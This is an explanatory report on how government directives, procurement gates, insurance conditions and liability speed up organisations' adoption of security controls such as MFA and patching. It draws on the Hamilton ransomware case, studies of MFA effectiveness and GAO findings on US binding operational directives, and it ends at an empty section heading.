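# How mandates, procurement rules, insurance requirements and liability speed up the adoption of security practices

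## How security rules are meant to speed up adoption

In cybersecurity, a control is a specific protective practice or tool, such as installing software fixes promptly or asking for a second proof of identity at login. Most of the controls that stop common attacks are established and well known. Vendors sell them and governments recommend them in free guidance, yet many organisations go years without them. The adoption lag is the time between a control becoming available and most of the relevant organisations using it properly.

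Governments, customers, insurers and courts try to shorten that lag with levers, which are rules or incentives that an outside party uses to make organisations adopt a control. A lever may be an order to a government agency, a condition of sale, a clause in a contract or insurance policy, a statute or a lawsuit. Each lever applies only to certain organisations, called the bound organisations, and depends on consequences for those that fail to comply.

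### An ordinary case of delay

The City of Hamilton in Ontario, Canada, knew about multi-factor authentication (MFA), a basic control that requires a second proof of identity besides a password at login, but did not have it in place when it needed it. A 2021 audit had warned staff of "critical weaknesses" in the city's security, the Hamilton Independent reported. In late 2022 the city's insurer asked for MFA, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025). Staff began the rollout in January 2024.

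On 25 February 2024, attackers got in through an internet-facing server and disabled roughly 80% of the city's network. They demanded about C$18.5 million, which the city did not pay. The attack disrupted business licensing, property tax and transit planning for weeks, and the city never recovered some systems, including its fire department's records management. Response and recovery had cost C$18.3 million by mid-2025. The insurer refused the city's claim because the policy excluded losses whose root cause was missing multi-factor authentication.

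The city manager told reporters that MFA was "a project that was in progress", according to CHCH's *Councillors seek answers after Hamilton denied insurance claim for 2024 cyberattack*, and nobody at the city had rejected it. The local broadcaster put the refused claim at C$5 million, so a valid policy would have paid little more than a quarter of the bill. The acting chief information officer told reporters that the breach would have happened even with MFA. This contradicts the insurer's finding, and both sides had an interest in their own version. The delay is undisputed, as the city had known of the insurer's condition for more than a year.

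### The controls

Patching means installing the vendor's fix for a flaw in software. Organisations have to keep doing it because researchers and attackers keep finding new flaws, and a fix only works once it is installed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, to help organisations decide what to fix first. In the UK, 34% of businesses have a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which questioned 2,112 businesses in late 2025 for DSIT and the Home Office, the UK's technology and interior ministries.

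MFA protects against stolen passwords, but some forms are stronger than others. If a user types a code from a phone into a fake login page, the attacker can pass it on to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant MFA prevents this by using proofs that a fake site cannot relay, such as a hardware key that responds only to the genuine web address. Among UK businesses, 47% used two-factor login of any kind, up from 40% a year earlier, and 90% of those with 250 or more employees did. A business that uses MFA may not use it on every system. Hamilton's mayor said that the city's missing MFA lay deeper within the organisation than the familiar phone code.

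Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on computers and servers that records activity, flags signs of attack and lets defenders respond, for instance by cutting an infected machine off from the network. Event logging records logins, changes to settings and network connections so that investigators can reconstruct what an intruder did. Both controls mostly work after an attacker is inside. Hamilton's attackers studied its systems covertly before encrypting anything, and good monitoring has a chance of exposing an intruder at that stage. In the UK, 32% of businesses had used security monitoring tools in the previous year.

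Encrypted connections scramble data travelling between two computers, so that someone on the network path can't read the data, and any change they make to it is detected. Secure websites use encrypted connections, and so do the virtual private networks (VPNs) that 36% of UK businesses provide for remote staff.

None of these controls replaces the others. Intruders already inside a network often exploit valid passwords and weak settings instead of software flaws, a technique known as living off the land. CISA, quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), recommends countering this by hardening settings, dividing networks into segments and enforcing phishing-resistant MFA. A rule or incentive that speeds up only patching can therefore achieve that goal and still leave attackers another way in.

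### Why organisations adopt late

Managers tend to cite price. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Unlocking MFA Adoption* (2024) asked small and medium-sized firms worldwide what would lead them to require MFA, allowing several answers. Cheaper products were the most common answer, at 44%, while 23% chose easier implementation, 19% a requirement by a major business partner and 17% lower insurance rates. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what firms would do under real pressure, but they suggest that many see expense and effort as the obstacle. In focus groups on single sign-on, which gives staff one login for many applications, CISA also found that small firms often kept manual passwords because these cost less at first, but then faced hidden administrative costs.

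Old systems make adoption more expensive. An ageing application may not support a second proof of identity, and replacing it can cost far more than the control itself. One small health and social care business told the UK survey's interviewers that under current economic strain it could not simply say "here's 18 grand, go and buy new computer systems". Even where the technology exists, it may be awkward to use. Das, Wang and Camp (2019), in *MFA is a Waste of Time!*, analysed 12,500 online comments about MFA apps and found that most of the commenters had trouble with things like first-time setup and device compatibility. People who post reviews are not a representative sample of users, and the products have changed since 2019, but the complaints help explain why a rollout takes more than buying licences.

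Organisations also need staff to do the security work. Only 3% of UK micro businesses (up to nine employees) had a person in an IT role looking after security, and in small businesses the job fell most often to a general office manager. Staffing was also a problem at Hamilton, a much larger organisation, whose auditor general blamed the limited progress since 2021 on a lack of resources, persistent understaffing in key security posts and frequent changes of leadership.

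Many organisations depend on vendors for security work they don't do themselves. They cannot install a fix until the vendor releases it. About half of UK businesses, and 70% of medium-sized ones, also rely on an outside security provider. Hamilton sought outside help after its 2021 audit but made minimal progress because that work was delayed. Customers could press vendors to do better, but only 22% of UK businesses give security a large weight when they buy software.

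The remaining reason is that breaches seem to cost most businesses little, and part of the damage falls on other people. DSIT and the Home Office found that the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and that even at the 95th percentile the figure was £4,000. The two ministries acknowledge that the survey captures rare, very large losses poorly, but a manager who judges by experience will still conclude that breaches are cheap. In Hamilton, part of the damage fell on residents who needed permits and on taxpayers who had no say in the MFA project.

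Suppose a security control costs £10,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious breach by two percentage points. Such a breach would cost the organisation £300,000 and its customers and partners another £400,000. The organisation's own expected saving is £6,000 a year, so on money alone it would decline the control, even though the expected saving to everyone is £14,000. A rule can change that decision by adding an expected penalty of more than £4,000 a year for not having the control, such as a one-in-ten yearly chance of a fine above £40,000. The expected penalty depends on both the size of the fine and the chance that anyone imposes it.

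The calculation assumes that an organisation could adopt the control but chooses not to. If the obstacle is instead hard-to-replace systems or a lack of staff, a bigger penalty may do little except increase the later loss. Hamilton faced a penalty of C$5 million and had a project under way, but the project was too slow.

### The levers and their sanctions

The levers differ most usefully in what happens to an organisation that fails.

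| Lever | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | What failure brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior's order | A government body with authority over others | The agencies beneath it | Reporting, scrutiny and pressure from above, often without a fine |
| Procurement gate | A buyer, often the state | Suppliers that want to sell to it | Loss of the sale |
| Contract condition | A card network, platform operator or large customer | Firms that depend on the relationship | Charges under the contract, or loss of it |
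| Insurance condition | An insurer | Applicants and policyholders | Refusal of cover, a higher premium or a refused claim |
| Statute | A legislature, through a regulator | Companies or products within its scope | A fine, or exclusion from the market |
| Liability | A court, after a claim by a victim or a government | Those who caused harm or gave false assurances | Damages |

The penalties for non-compliance take effect at different times. A supplier loses business as soon as it fails to meet a procurement requirement, even if no attack has occurred. Damages and refused insurance claims come only after harm, so a manager can dismiss them as unlikely. A superior's order may carry no financial penalty. When CISA told US civilian agencies in 2021 to fix the flaws in its KEV catalog by set dates, it made them report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, as SecurityWeek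 noted. Such an order relies on authority and the fear of embarrassment. The overrun, which is the time between a rule's deadline and actual compliance, is one measure of whether that pressure is enough.

Security rules also differ in how many organisations they can reach. An insurance condition can influence only organisations that have insurance and know its terms. In the UK, 47% of businesses reported some form of cyber cover, mostly as part of a wider policy, and 22% did not know whether they had any, even though the interviewers had asked to speak to the person most responsible for security.

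A mandate for government agencies can lead to requirements for their suppliers. After CISA issued a new patching order to agencies in June 2026 (Binding Operational Directive 26-04), FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US federal use, announced that matching rules would become mandatory by 7 December 2026. Companies that CISA cannot command would therefore have to follow these rules to sell cloud services to agencies. The directive does not apply to federal contractors either, but the legal alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that agencies must review their contracts with the firms that support or run their systems.

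### Stating a duty and checking it

A rule can impose a duty without anyone checking whether organisations meet it. Checking makes it more likely that failure has consequences, and it reveals problems while there is still time to fix them. Hamilton's insurance policy stated its condition clearly, but the city faced no consequence for failing to meet it until it made a claim, which was too late to protect the city.

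A councillor said that Hamilton knew in 2023 that it did not comply with its insurance requirements, and complained that staff had not told the council. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, is therefore too kind when it presents the city as an organisation that wrongly believed it had the required controls. The staff who knew did not finish the work, and the council could not demand that they do so because it had not been told. A yearly check with results sent to the council might have prevented this. The city has since strengthened its controls and renewed its cover, though the attack alone would have been reason enough to do so.

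Checks come in two main forms. An attestation is an organisation's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. It is quick and cheap, and thousands of organisations can sign one in the same month, but the signatory may be mistaken or lying. Certification is a formal finding, by an assessor or scheme, that an organisation or product meets a standard. It should be more reliable, though that depends on how much the assessor tests, and it is slower because assessors are few and charge for their time. The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies organisations against five areas of basic technical controls, gives an idea of the gap between self-reporting and certification. In the UK survey, 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, and 5% held the certificate. Some of the gap must come from firms that never applied, since only 17% of businesses had heard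 of the scheme. Some may also come from firms whose controls would not pass, but the survey data don't show how many firms are in each group.

Either form can lead to paper compliance, where an organisation meets the documented requirements without gaining the security the rule was meant to produce. For example, a firm can truthfully declare that it "uses MFA" even if its most important servers don't require it.

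### Why AI makes delay more costly

Defenders have roughly as long to install the fix for a newly discovered flaw as attackers need to work out how to exploit it. AI systems that quickly find and exploit flaws shorten this period. Two CISA officials, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, wrote that AI is helping both researchers and adversaries find flaws, and that defenders are already struggling to keep up. They cited Verizon's annual breach report, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. A 43-day delay leaves a system exposed for about two weeks if attackers need a month to build an exploit, and for about six weeks if they need a day.

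Regulators have begun to respond, so far partly by encouraging firms to act. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and HM Treasury jointly urged UK-regulated financial firms to plan for the cyber risks of frontier AI, according to ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute.

Faster attackers put more pressure on some controls than on others. Organisations have to patch each new flaw, so when attackers speed up, patching must become permanently faster. MFA, logging and encrypted connections also need upkeep, but most of the effort goes into a single rollout, and an organisation that finishes it before attackers speed up keeps much of the benefit afterwards. For those controls, a rule that takes effect a year earlier may be worth more than one with a harsher penalty.

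## Measuring how much time a rule saves

A rule saves time if organisations adopt a control earlier than they would have without the rule. Researchers can't observe when organisations would otherwise have adopted it, so they have to estimate the date. They define the control, decide which organisations to count, date each stage of the rule, find a comparison group and convert the difference in adoption into months. They then need to assess how much harm the control prevents, because adopting a useless control earlier has no benefit.

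### Defining the control and the denominator

A firm that "uses MFA" may require it only of administrators on one system, or of all staff at every login. Researchers have to use one definition throughout, or a change in wording may look like a change in security. They also have to choose the denominator, the set of organisations among which they count adopters, because a rule for government suppliers may reach nearly all of those suppliers and hardly any other businesses.

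Effective coverage takes both problems into account:

Effective coverage = share of organisations bound × share of those complying × share of compliers with the control working

Suppose a hypothetical rule binds 30% of organisations, 80% of those comply, and the control works properly in 75% of the compliers. Effective coverage is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 18%, although the regulator can truthfully report 80% compliance. Perfect compliance would raise effective coverage only to 22.5%.

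The share of organisations with the control working is usually the hardest to measure. Many organisations that use MFA leave gaps, particularly in the service accounts that software uses to log in without a person, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. Patching has a similar problem, since a count of installed patches doesn't show how long systems stayed exposed. Microsoft (2026) recommends that organisations instead report how long they take to deal with a threat.

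### Dating the stages

Much of the adoption lag may pass before anyone proposes a rule. Once an authority decides to act, the remaining delay has three parts:

- **Drafting time** runs from the decision to act until the authority publishes the final rule.
- **The notice period** runs from publication to the deadline.
- **The overrun** comes last. Organisations comply on different days, so researchers need a threshold for its end, such as the day when 90% of bound organisations comply.

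A shorter notice period doesn't necessarily save time. Firms that must replace old systems or hire staff may miss an early deadline and comply no sooner than they would have under a later one. Researchers should therefore compare rules by when firms actually comply.

California's 2002 data breach law, the first of its kind in the US, shows how much the stages can vary. It required companies to tell customers when someone accessed their personal data without authorisation. According to *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019), legislators acted quickly after hackers broke into a state data centre that held information about them. The governor signed the bill on 25 September 2002 and it took effect on 1 July 2003, a notice period of about nine months. No other state had a similar law in force until 2005, and the last states enacted theirs in 2018.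 For firms outside California, the wait for a legislature to act was far longer than any notice period.

### Finding a comparison group

If researchers only compare adoption before and after a rule among the organisations it covers, they attribute to the rule the effects of everything else that happened in between. They usually address this with difference in differences, a method that takes the change among covered organisations and subtracts the change among similar organisations the rule doesn't cover. This works only if adoption in both groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the trends were parallel before the rule.

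Murciano-Goroff used this method on the California law. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, stores the technical headers that web servers send with each page. He used these headers to work out which server software 213,810 US companies were running each month and how old each version was. To test the law, he needed firms outside California with few Californian customers, so he used local businesses such as restaurants, shops and nursing homes, and left out the three neighbouring states.

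Among firms using Apache, a popular open-source web server, the breach disclosure law led Californian firms to run software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have, compared with an average software age of 19 months. For firms with more than 250 employees, the gain was about a month and a half. The law did not require firms to update anything, so these gains came only from the pressure of having to disclose a breach.

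In July 2002, two months before the governor signed the bill, news of a security flaw in Apache led many firms to update their servers, wherever they were based. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of that news with the law's, so Murciano-Goroff excluded the months before the announcement.

The event being studied can also affect the comparison group. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined whether customers left Home Depot, a US home improvement chain, after its 2014 data breach. The study could not use its rival Lowe's for comparison, because customers who left Home Depot would probably have gone there. Instead it compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, and found no evidence of lost sales. If customers rarely punish a breach, that may explain why the California law had such a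 small effect. Firms bound by a security rule may also press partners that are not bound by it to adopt the same control, which would narrow the gap between the groups and make the rule's effect look smaller than it is.

### Converting the difference into months

In this invented example, a rule requires some firms to adopt multi-factor authentication (MFA). Over 24 months, adoption rises from 40% to 80% among those firms and from 35% to 55% among the others. The gains are 40 and 20 percentage points, so the difference in differences is 20 points.

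To turn points into months, researchers must assume something about how adoption spreads. They often assume a logistic curve, an S-shape on which adoption starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and slows again when only reluctant firms remain. The odds of adoption are the share of firms with the control divided by the share without it. On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) rises by the same amount every month.

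| Group | Log-odds at the start | Log-odds after 24 months | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound firms | ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405 | ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386 | 1.79 |
| Unbound firms | ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.619 | ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.201 | 0.82 |

The unbound firms' log-odds rose by 0.82 in 24 months, or 0.0342 a month. At that rate, the bound firms' rise of 1.79 would have taken 1.79 / 0.0342, or about 52 months. It took 24 months, so the rule saved about 28.

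This calculation assumes that bound firms would have moved at the unbound firms' pace, and that this pace would have continued for 52 months, although the data cover only 24. It also assumes that every firm would eventually adopt MFA. If a tenth of firms never would, the saving would be 37 months. If adoption followed a straight line instead of a logistic curve, the saving would be 24 months. Small measurement errors can also change the result substantially. If the unbound firms had reached 60% instead of 55%, the saving would fall to 18 months.

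The time saved also depends on the level of adoption at which it is measured. If adoption among the firms bound by the rule followed a logistic curve, they reached 60% in about 11 months instead of 24, a saving of only 13 months. The rule saves more time at 80% because it reaches firms that would otherwise have adopted very late.

### Errors that inflate the result

Researchers can misjudge a rule's effect when firms act before the deadline. A baseline taken on the day of the deadline misses everything firms did during the notice period, which makes the effect look too small. The effect looks too large if firms covered by the rule merely brought forward projects planned for the following year. In that case, the gap in adoption between covered and uncovered firms is widest around the deadline and shrinks as uncovered firms carry out similar plans, so researchers should measure again a year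 or two later.

Authorities often require a control when it is already spreading. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, by Microsoft researchers (Meyer, Burt et al., 2023), reports that MFA adoption rose by more than 400% between 2019 and 2022. Almost any MFA rule from those years would therefore look successful in a simple before-and-after comparison.

Rules also tend to cover the most urgent cases. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known software flaws, and CISA's KEV catalog lists flaws from that small group. Organisations have good reason to fix these quickly even without an order, so comparing their fix times with those of ordinary flaws would overstate how much time the order saves. It is better to compare how quickly organisations fix the same flaws when they are bound by the order and when they are not, as the security ratings firm Bitsight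 has done with federal agencies and other organisations.

Self-reported data add another bias, because firms bound by a rule have a reason to claim that they comply. If 80% of the bound firms in the invented example reported having MFA but only 70% had it, the time saved would be 13 months instead of 28. Scans from outside avoid this problem but cover only systems that face the internet. Murciano-Goroff's server records did not depend on firms' own reports, but the software version was hidden in about a tenth of the observations.

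### How much harm a control prevents

The benefit of an earlier rule depends on the extra months of protection, the monthly chance of a breach and the share of breaches that the control prevents. Murciano-Goroff's data allow a rough estimate of the California law's benefit. He found that companies with older server software were more likely to suffer a publicly recorded hack. He does not claim that the software's age caused the difference, but if it did, making the software 1.7% newer would cut the odds of a hack by about 0.3%.

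*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of which controls work for real organisations facing real attackers. The strongest predictor of incidents was the attack surface, meaning the systems and services an attacker can reach. Organisations can shrink it by hardening settings and closing unneeded network connections. Patching speed was the second strongest predictor. Monitoring and MFA were also associated with fewer incidents.

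Most of these studies show only correlation. Organisations with MFA were less likely to pay a ransom than those without it (69% against 81%), but MFA does nothing to restore encrypted files, so the organisations that had it were probably better run in general. Bias can also make security look less effective than it is, since banks invest heavily in it and still suffer many attacks because criminals target them. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm produce spurious results for such reasons. Eleven of the 18 studies also came from industry. One is a claims report from Coalition, a cyber insurer where Woods and Seymour both have posts.

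The evidence on MFA depends on whether researchers count accounts or organisations. Meyer and colleagues studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service over five months in 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious activity to identify the accounts attackers had taken over, and the researchers scaled these counts up to all accounts. They estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of those with it, a 99.22% reduction in risk. The scaling greatly affected the result, since the specialists found about ten times as many compromised accounts without MFA as with it, while the scaled-up ratio was about 119 to one.

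The check on leaked passwords is more direct. Attackers had the passwords to 7,861 accounts with MFA and tried to use them. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. It failed in 1.66% of cases with text-message codes and in just under 1% with Microsoft's authentication app.

Organisations seem to gain less from MFA than individual accounts do. In claims data from the insurance broker Marsh, MFA had the weakest association with fewer claims of the 11 controls tested. Woods and Seymour suggest that inconsistent rollout may be one cause. The account-level rates show how a few unprotected accounts could have this effect. In an organisation with 1,000 accounts, all with MFA, the chance that attackers compromise at least one account in five months is about 8%. If 50 of those accounts lack MFA, the chance rises to about 44%. Both figures assume that accounts are compromised independently.

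Woods and Seymour conclude that mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk, because how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one. This goes beyond their evidence, since the studies compared organisations with different security and did not test mandates. One survey they reviewed also found that only 42% of firms with six basic controls, including prompt updates, MFA and EDR, reported an attack in the past year, against 80% of the others. The review gives better support to rules that specify a result, such as how fast to patch, or that check whether a control works.

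### Attacks that get around MFA

Meyer and colleagues' data are from 2022, and criminals can now rent services that defeat the common forms of MFA. These services relay the victim's code from a fake login page and steal the session token that keeps a browser logged in, so the attacker can enter without another check. One such service, VoidProxy, gets past codes from text messages and authentication apps, according to Okta's *Why basic MFA isn't enough to defeat modern phishing*. Okta sells a phishing-resistant alternative, but others describe the same problem. Microsoft, which disrupted a service called Tycoon2FA with Europol, found that criminals had used it against nearly every sector. Sophos (2026) reported that a continuing lack of phishing-resistant MFA let attackers get in quietly.

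In *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, Microsoft still said in 2025 that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. That figure can be true even if MFA bypass is a serious problem. The Record reported in *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* that more than 97% of identity attacks are attacks on passwords, and most of these are automated guesses that any form of MFA should stop. The percentage of all attempts blocked is therefore little evidence of how well MFA stops the few attacks that criminals design to get around it.

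Successful intrusions are a better but still imperfect guide. Attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). These figures do not show how many victims had MFA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* reports that the share attributed to social engineering fell from 15% to 7%, so part of the rise in phishing may reflect a change in how investigators classified cases. Attacks on internet-facing applications rose from 15% to 24%, and MFA does little to stop those that exploit a software flaw.

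Researchers should now count phishing-resistant MFA separately from other forms. If the firms in the invented example had met the rule with text-message codes, they would have gained 28 months of protection against password guessing but very little protection against an attacker who relays the code.

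## Ordering government agencies to patch by a deadline

Since 2015, the US government has ordered its civilian agencies to fix security flaws by set deadlines through binding operational directives (BODs), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now issues through CISA. Agencies carried out some of these orders within months but finished another almost two years late, mostly because the orders required very different kinds of work.

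### How a directive works

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue directives in consultation with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets. The law also requires agencies to comply with them, as CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) notes. These directives don't apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems.

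The best evidence on the early directives comes from GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. The auditors studied five directives across the 99 agencies that DHS tracked, from the Treasury to the Marine Mammal Commission. They also looked closely at 12 agencies, chosen at random from those that spent more than $30 million a year on cybersecurity. At the time, DHS was meant to take each directive through five steps:

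1. Staff identify a threat and decide whether an order is the best way to deal with it.
2. They draft the order, sometimes test it in a dry run with a few agencies, and send it to OMB and other bodies for comment.
3. They notify every agency by email and telephone within 24 hours of signing.
4. Agencies do the work and report on it. DHS scans their systems where it can and sends out scorecards.
5. DHS closes the directive after validating that every agency has finished, or replaces it with a new one.

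An agency that misses a deadline usually has to send DHS a plan and update it every month. If the agency doesn't cooperate, DHS can take the matter to its senior officials, which it had done 22 times by the time of the audit. None of these steps involves a fine. OMB can apply more pressure because it has power over budgets, but DHS, which sets the deadlines, doesn't control the money needed to meet them. In 2019 DHS suggested that OMB consider giving agencies extra funds to carry out directives.

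DHS can write an order quickly, partly because it needs no vote or public consultation, but this speed can leave little time for outside technical advice. FISMA requires DHS to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards. NIST officials told GAO that DHS often contacted them only a week or two before issuing a directive and did not always use their technical comments.

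### Flaws that DHS could see from outside

The first directive, BOD 15-01, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems. DHS scanned those systems itself, so it could check the results without relying on the agencies' own reports, and sent each agency a weekly list of what it found. Over four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws on time.

| Year beginning 21 May | Closed within 30 days | Median days to close | Average days to close |
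|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few flaws stayed open for a very long time. The average fell by more than the median over the first three years, which suggests that agencies made the most progress on these neglected flaws.

DHS credited the improvement partly to its clear expectations and deadlines. This is plausible, since agencies had no fixed time limit for patching critical flaws before the directive. But GAO gives no figures from before May 2015, so the first year may already have been better than earlier years, or agencies may have been improving anyway. The weekly scans may also have helped as much as the deadline, by revealing flaws that agencies didn't know about.

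DHS blamed the poor fourth year on a 35-day partial government shutdown, when many of the employees who fix flaws were on forced leave. The shutdown probably explains only part of the fall. It could directly cause agencies to miss the 30-day deadline only for flaws that DHS found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, a period covering 18% of the year. If DHS found flaws at an even rate, and agencies missed the deadline for every flaw found in that period but otherwise matched the previous year's 85%, they would still have closed about 70% on time, not 61%. A backlog after the shutdown or a burst of flaws around that time could account for the rest, but we can't tell from yearly figures.

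In April 2019 DHS replaced the directive with a stricter one, BOD 19-02, which cut the limit for critical flaws to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for the next most serious category.

### When a fix means replacing equipment

On 30 August 2016 DHS published a report on hacking tools that targeted firewalls and other network equipment, including Cisco devices. Four weeks later it issued BOD 16-02, which gave agencies 45 days to make the fixes the report recommended. After six months agencies had dealt with about half of the affected devices. CISA reported that they finished in October 2018, after securing more than 11,000 devices.

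Drafting therefore took at most about four weeks after the report. Agencies then had six weeks to comply, and the work ran almost two years past the deadline. Even if DHS had issued the order on the day of its report, agencies would have gained only a month. CISA officials said the delay arose because agencies had to replace many devices that had reached the end of their supported life, including some essential to their work. Forty-five days is very little time to buy and install new equipment, whatever pressure an agency is under.

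The completion date is uncertain. Of the 12 agencies that GAO examined, five reported meeting the deadline, five sent plans with completion dates between April 2017 and October 2018, and two could not demonstrate that they had finished. CISA nevertheless reported that all agencies had finished. It had no independent evidence of this because the devices were inside agency networks, where its scans could not reach them.

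Agencies carried out BOD 17-01 much faster. The September 2017 directive ordered them to remove products made by Kaspersky, a security software company that DHS feared the Russian government could exploit. Agencies had 30 days to look for the products, 60 to make a plan and 90 to begin removing them. By April 2018 every agency had either removed the software or declared that it had none.

This was an easier task because 10 of the 12 agencies found nothing to remove. The directive also excluded Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products, which would have been harder to find. Congress wrote a ban into law in December 2017, so the directive served as a quick temporary measure while legislators acted.

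### How the count changes the verdict

BOD 18-01, issued in October 2017, required agencies to encrypt connections to their public websites and turn off outdated forms of encryption. Agencies also had to use a standard called DMARC to tell other mail servers to reject messages that falsely claimed to come from an agency's address. The deadlines ranged from 90 days to a year. OMB had already required encrypted connections on public federal websites in June 2015.

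DHS scans of agencies' internet domains showed that, by May 2019, agencies had met each requirement on between 83% and 99% of their domains. The same scans showed that only six of the 83 agencies with usable data, or 7%, had met every requirement on every domain.

The gap is so large because some agencies have thousands of systems to check, and a single failure keeps an agency from being counted as fully compliant. One of the 12 agencies had two email domains and ten web hosts, while another had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. If each check had a 99% chance of success and the results were independent, an agency with 40 checks would pass them all about 67% of the time, and one with 300 checks about 5% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that the share of fully compliant agencies can be low even when adoption is widespread.

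The completion rate for each requirement better measures how widely the controls spread, while the share of fully compliant agencies helps identify who still has work to do. Neither measures how much harm the remaining gaps could cause, because an abandoned test page counts as much as a system that handles tax records.

Agencies could also lose compliance after achieving it. Between October 2018 and May 2019, three agencies reached full compliance and three others lost it. Agencies keep adding websites and mail servers, and each one has to meet the requirements.

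Some failures to comply were beyond an agency's control. More than 50 agencies relied on email vendors that did not let them turn off 3DES, an old form of encryption that the directive banned. DHS granted a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline. The directive could not bind the vendors, so DHS negotiated with them on the agencies' behalf. One vendor began retiring 3DES in February 2019, and another later released a tool that let agencies remove it.

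The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, told GAO that CISA had not coordinated with it on vendor issues before issuing the directive. With a few more weeks of drafting to consult the agency, DHS might have discovered the problem sooner and avoided months of overrun.

### The most important systems

BOD 18-02, issued in May 2018, applied to high value assets, meaning information and systems that an agency needs for its main work or that would be especially valuable to an adversary. DHS teams assessed the systems, and agencies then had 30 days to fix major or critical weaknesses or send DHS a plan.

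By the end of September 2019 these assessments had found 196 such weaknesses. Agencies failed to fix 160 of them within 30 days, and 75 were still open in early October. On a separate DHS measure, agencies fixed about 30% on time, well below the target of 45%. Many were flaws in network design, such as a lack of barriers between parts of a network, and fixing them required new equipment, planning and testing. One agency expected the work to take more than a year. A 30-day limit for weaknesses like these mostly produces plans, which may still be useful if someone follows them up.

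DHS also fell behind on the assessments that the order depended on. Its own rules required at least 142 a year, but it completed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in 2019, which the programme's manager blamed on a lack of resources. It also had not yet issued the guidance that agencies and outside assessors needed to review another 639 important systems.

DHS independently validated agencies' reported actions for only two of the five directives, the one on critical flaws and the one on email and websites. For the other three, it relied on the agencies' own reports. GAO accepted that DHS could not check everything, but recommended that it validate some of the reported actions, selected according to risk. DHS agreed and planned to have a strategy ready by September 2020.

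GAO concluded that the directives had often been effective, but its evidence shows only that agencies improved their security after DHS issued them, especially where scans could confirm the work. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how many months sooner agencies made these improvements because of the directives.

### The catalog of exploited flaws

In November 2021 CISA issued BOD 22-01, which created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers had used, and ordered agencies to fix every flaw on it. Earlier patching directives had ranked flaws by severity. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies had 14 days under BOD 22-01 to fix newer flaws and six months to fix older ones. Tenable sells vulnerability management software, so it benefits from stricter patching rules.

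Organisations outside CISA's authority also use the public catalog to set priorities. In *KEVology*, Tod Beardsley, who used to lead the catalog team at CISA, warns that people often treat it as a simple compliance checklist when it is meant as a signal to help them decide what to fix first. BOD 22-01 did make it a checklist for federal agencies, because each listing set a patching deadline that didn't depend on whether the flaw gave attackers total or partial control of a system.

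Bitsight found that organisations took a median of about 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. Since listed flaws are more urgent anyway, this doesn't show that a listing saves 447 days.

Bitsight found that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines for fixing listed flaws. Accounts of the study differ on whether agencies were 56% or 63% more likely to do so, but the difference matters little in practice. If 40% of other organisations met a deadline, the lower figure would mean that 62% of agencies did, and the higher figure 65%.

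Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of BOD 22-01. Federal agencies also received regular scans from CISA and had been under the 15-day limit of BOD 19-02 since 2019, so their advantage may come from the directives and scans together. But some organisations outside government follow the catalog voluntarily, which makes the federal advantage smaller than the catalog's effect.

Verizon's 43-day median covers organisations in general, so it doesn't measure federal compliance. But it is about three times the 14 days that agencies had to fix newer flaws, which suggests that publishing a list of urgent flaws isn't enough to get most organisations to fix them quickly.

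### Sorting flaws by risk

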